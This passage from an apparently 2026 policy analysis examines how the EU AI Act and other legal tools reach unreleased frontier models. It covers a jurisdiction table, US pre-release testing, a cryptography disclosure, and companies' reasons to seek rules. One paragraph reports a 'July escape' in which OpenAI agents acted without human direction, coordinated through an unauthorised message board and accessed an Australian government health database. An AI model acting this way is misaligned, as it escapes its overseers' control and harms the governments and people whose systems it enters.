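Another provision covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU. If the model wrote code for an application with European customers, the Commission could argue that those customers were using the model's output. The connection would be much weaker if the model only helped researchers find a better training method. The table gives the most plausible reading for a model with systemic risk.

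| What the company does with the model | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Sells it in the EU | Yes |
| Tests it before selling it in the EU | Probably not during the tests, but the company may later have to show how it managed the risks |
| Lets staff in an EU office use it | Arguably, as own use in the EU |
| Uses it in the United States to write software for European customers | Arguably, through its output |
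| Uses it in the United States only for research | Probably not |

The last row matters because unreleased models could still cause harm, and companies can use powerful models internally long before they sell them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. Some researchers worry most about models that help design their own successors, because capabilities could then grow faster than people could check them. A company whose models did this well might need foreign customers less, at least for a while.

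The July escape shows that an unreleased model can also do harm outside the company, so a country can be harmed by a model that nobody has offered for sale there. OpenAI's agents acted without human direction and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Another incident with OpenAI's models affected a German website.

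A government can respond after such an attack, but its legal tools are poorly suited to the task. Criminal laws against hacking generally require intent, which is hard to prove when agents act without instructions. A victim suing for damages would need evidence from inside the company. The Paris signatories recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage that crosses borders, but did not propose a rule.

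Even a law that clearly covered unreleased models would be hard to enforce without inspectors in the United States. European officials could require an American company to provide records as a condition of its other business in Europe, and fine it for false answers. An employee could also use the confidential reporting tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), though European law would do little to protect an employee in San Francisco from being fired. The Commission would have almost no leverage over a company with no business in Europe.

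### What Washington learns first

The US government has much better access to unreleased models than any foreign regulator, even though no law compels developers to provide it. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to CSIS. Google and xAI give American officials this early access although neither signed the Paris Declaration. The US government can also restrict other countries' access, as its June order against Anthropic showed.

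The companies' cryptography findings gave Washington another advantage. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

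Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had learned of the discovery from US officials and confirmed that it was new and valid. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, though their statement did not announce a pause.

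Telling one government first was defensible, because a weakness in widely used cryptography becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, and a notice to dozens of governments would probably have leaked. But the National Security Agency also spies on foreign communications, so other governments have reason to want their own warning. Less than a month earlier, in Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic had supported timely information sharing. The declaration has no rule on which government a company should tell first, and its wording on sharing covers incidents and other warning signs of serious harm.

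The AI Act wouldn't have helped much either. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A mathematical discovery that nobody has yet misused has caused no such harm. Foreign governments that want early warning of such findings would need a separate agreement with the companies, and Washington could forbid the companies to honour it.

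### Why some companies want rules

Some developers ask for international rules even though their government opposes them. On 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape rules and standards for AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The article's account of the proposals relies on two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

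One plausible reason is sincere worry, since these executives know better than most people what their models can do. They also have commercial reasons. A developer that spends months on safety testing loses less if its rivals have to do the same, and one set of rules costs less to follow than a different set for each country. Visible oversight may also reassure customers and governments that hesitate to depend on foreign AI.

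Companies also try to influence what the rules contain. Anthropic published a model framework for lawmakers that it said could apply at state, federal or international level. CSIS compares nine frameworks, counts Anthropic's among the lightest, and is surprised that it omits measures to protect a model's parameters from theft. CSIS suggests that companies may favour light rules because they want flexibility, not necessarily because they want less safety. A government still can't tell from a company's support for regulation whether the company would support a rule that delayed its next model.

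Willing companies can give foreign governments help that those governments would struggle to compel. They can open models to testers, explain how an incident happened and show that a proposed safeguard works in practice. Their support also makes it harder for opponents to argue that a rule would destroy the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic could already do most of this for any government they trusted, unless the US government objected.

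AI companies can't bind their competitors. If Anthropic delays a model for further tests, Meta can release its own, and Anthropic's customers may leave. The pressure to match competitors grows as the delay gets longer. A later chief executive can also drop a voluntary policy, and no company can promise to disobey its own government. The US government is the only one with authority over all the leading American developers, so Amodei and Hassabis had practical reasons to want it in charge.
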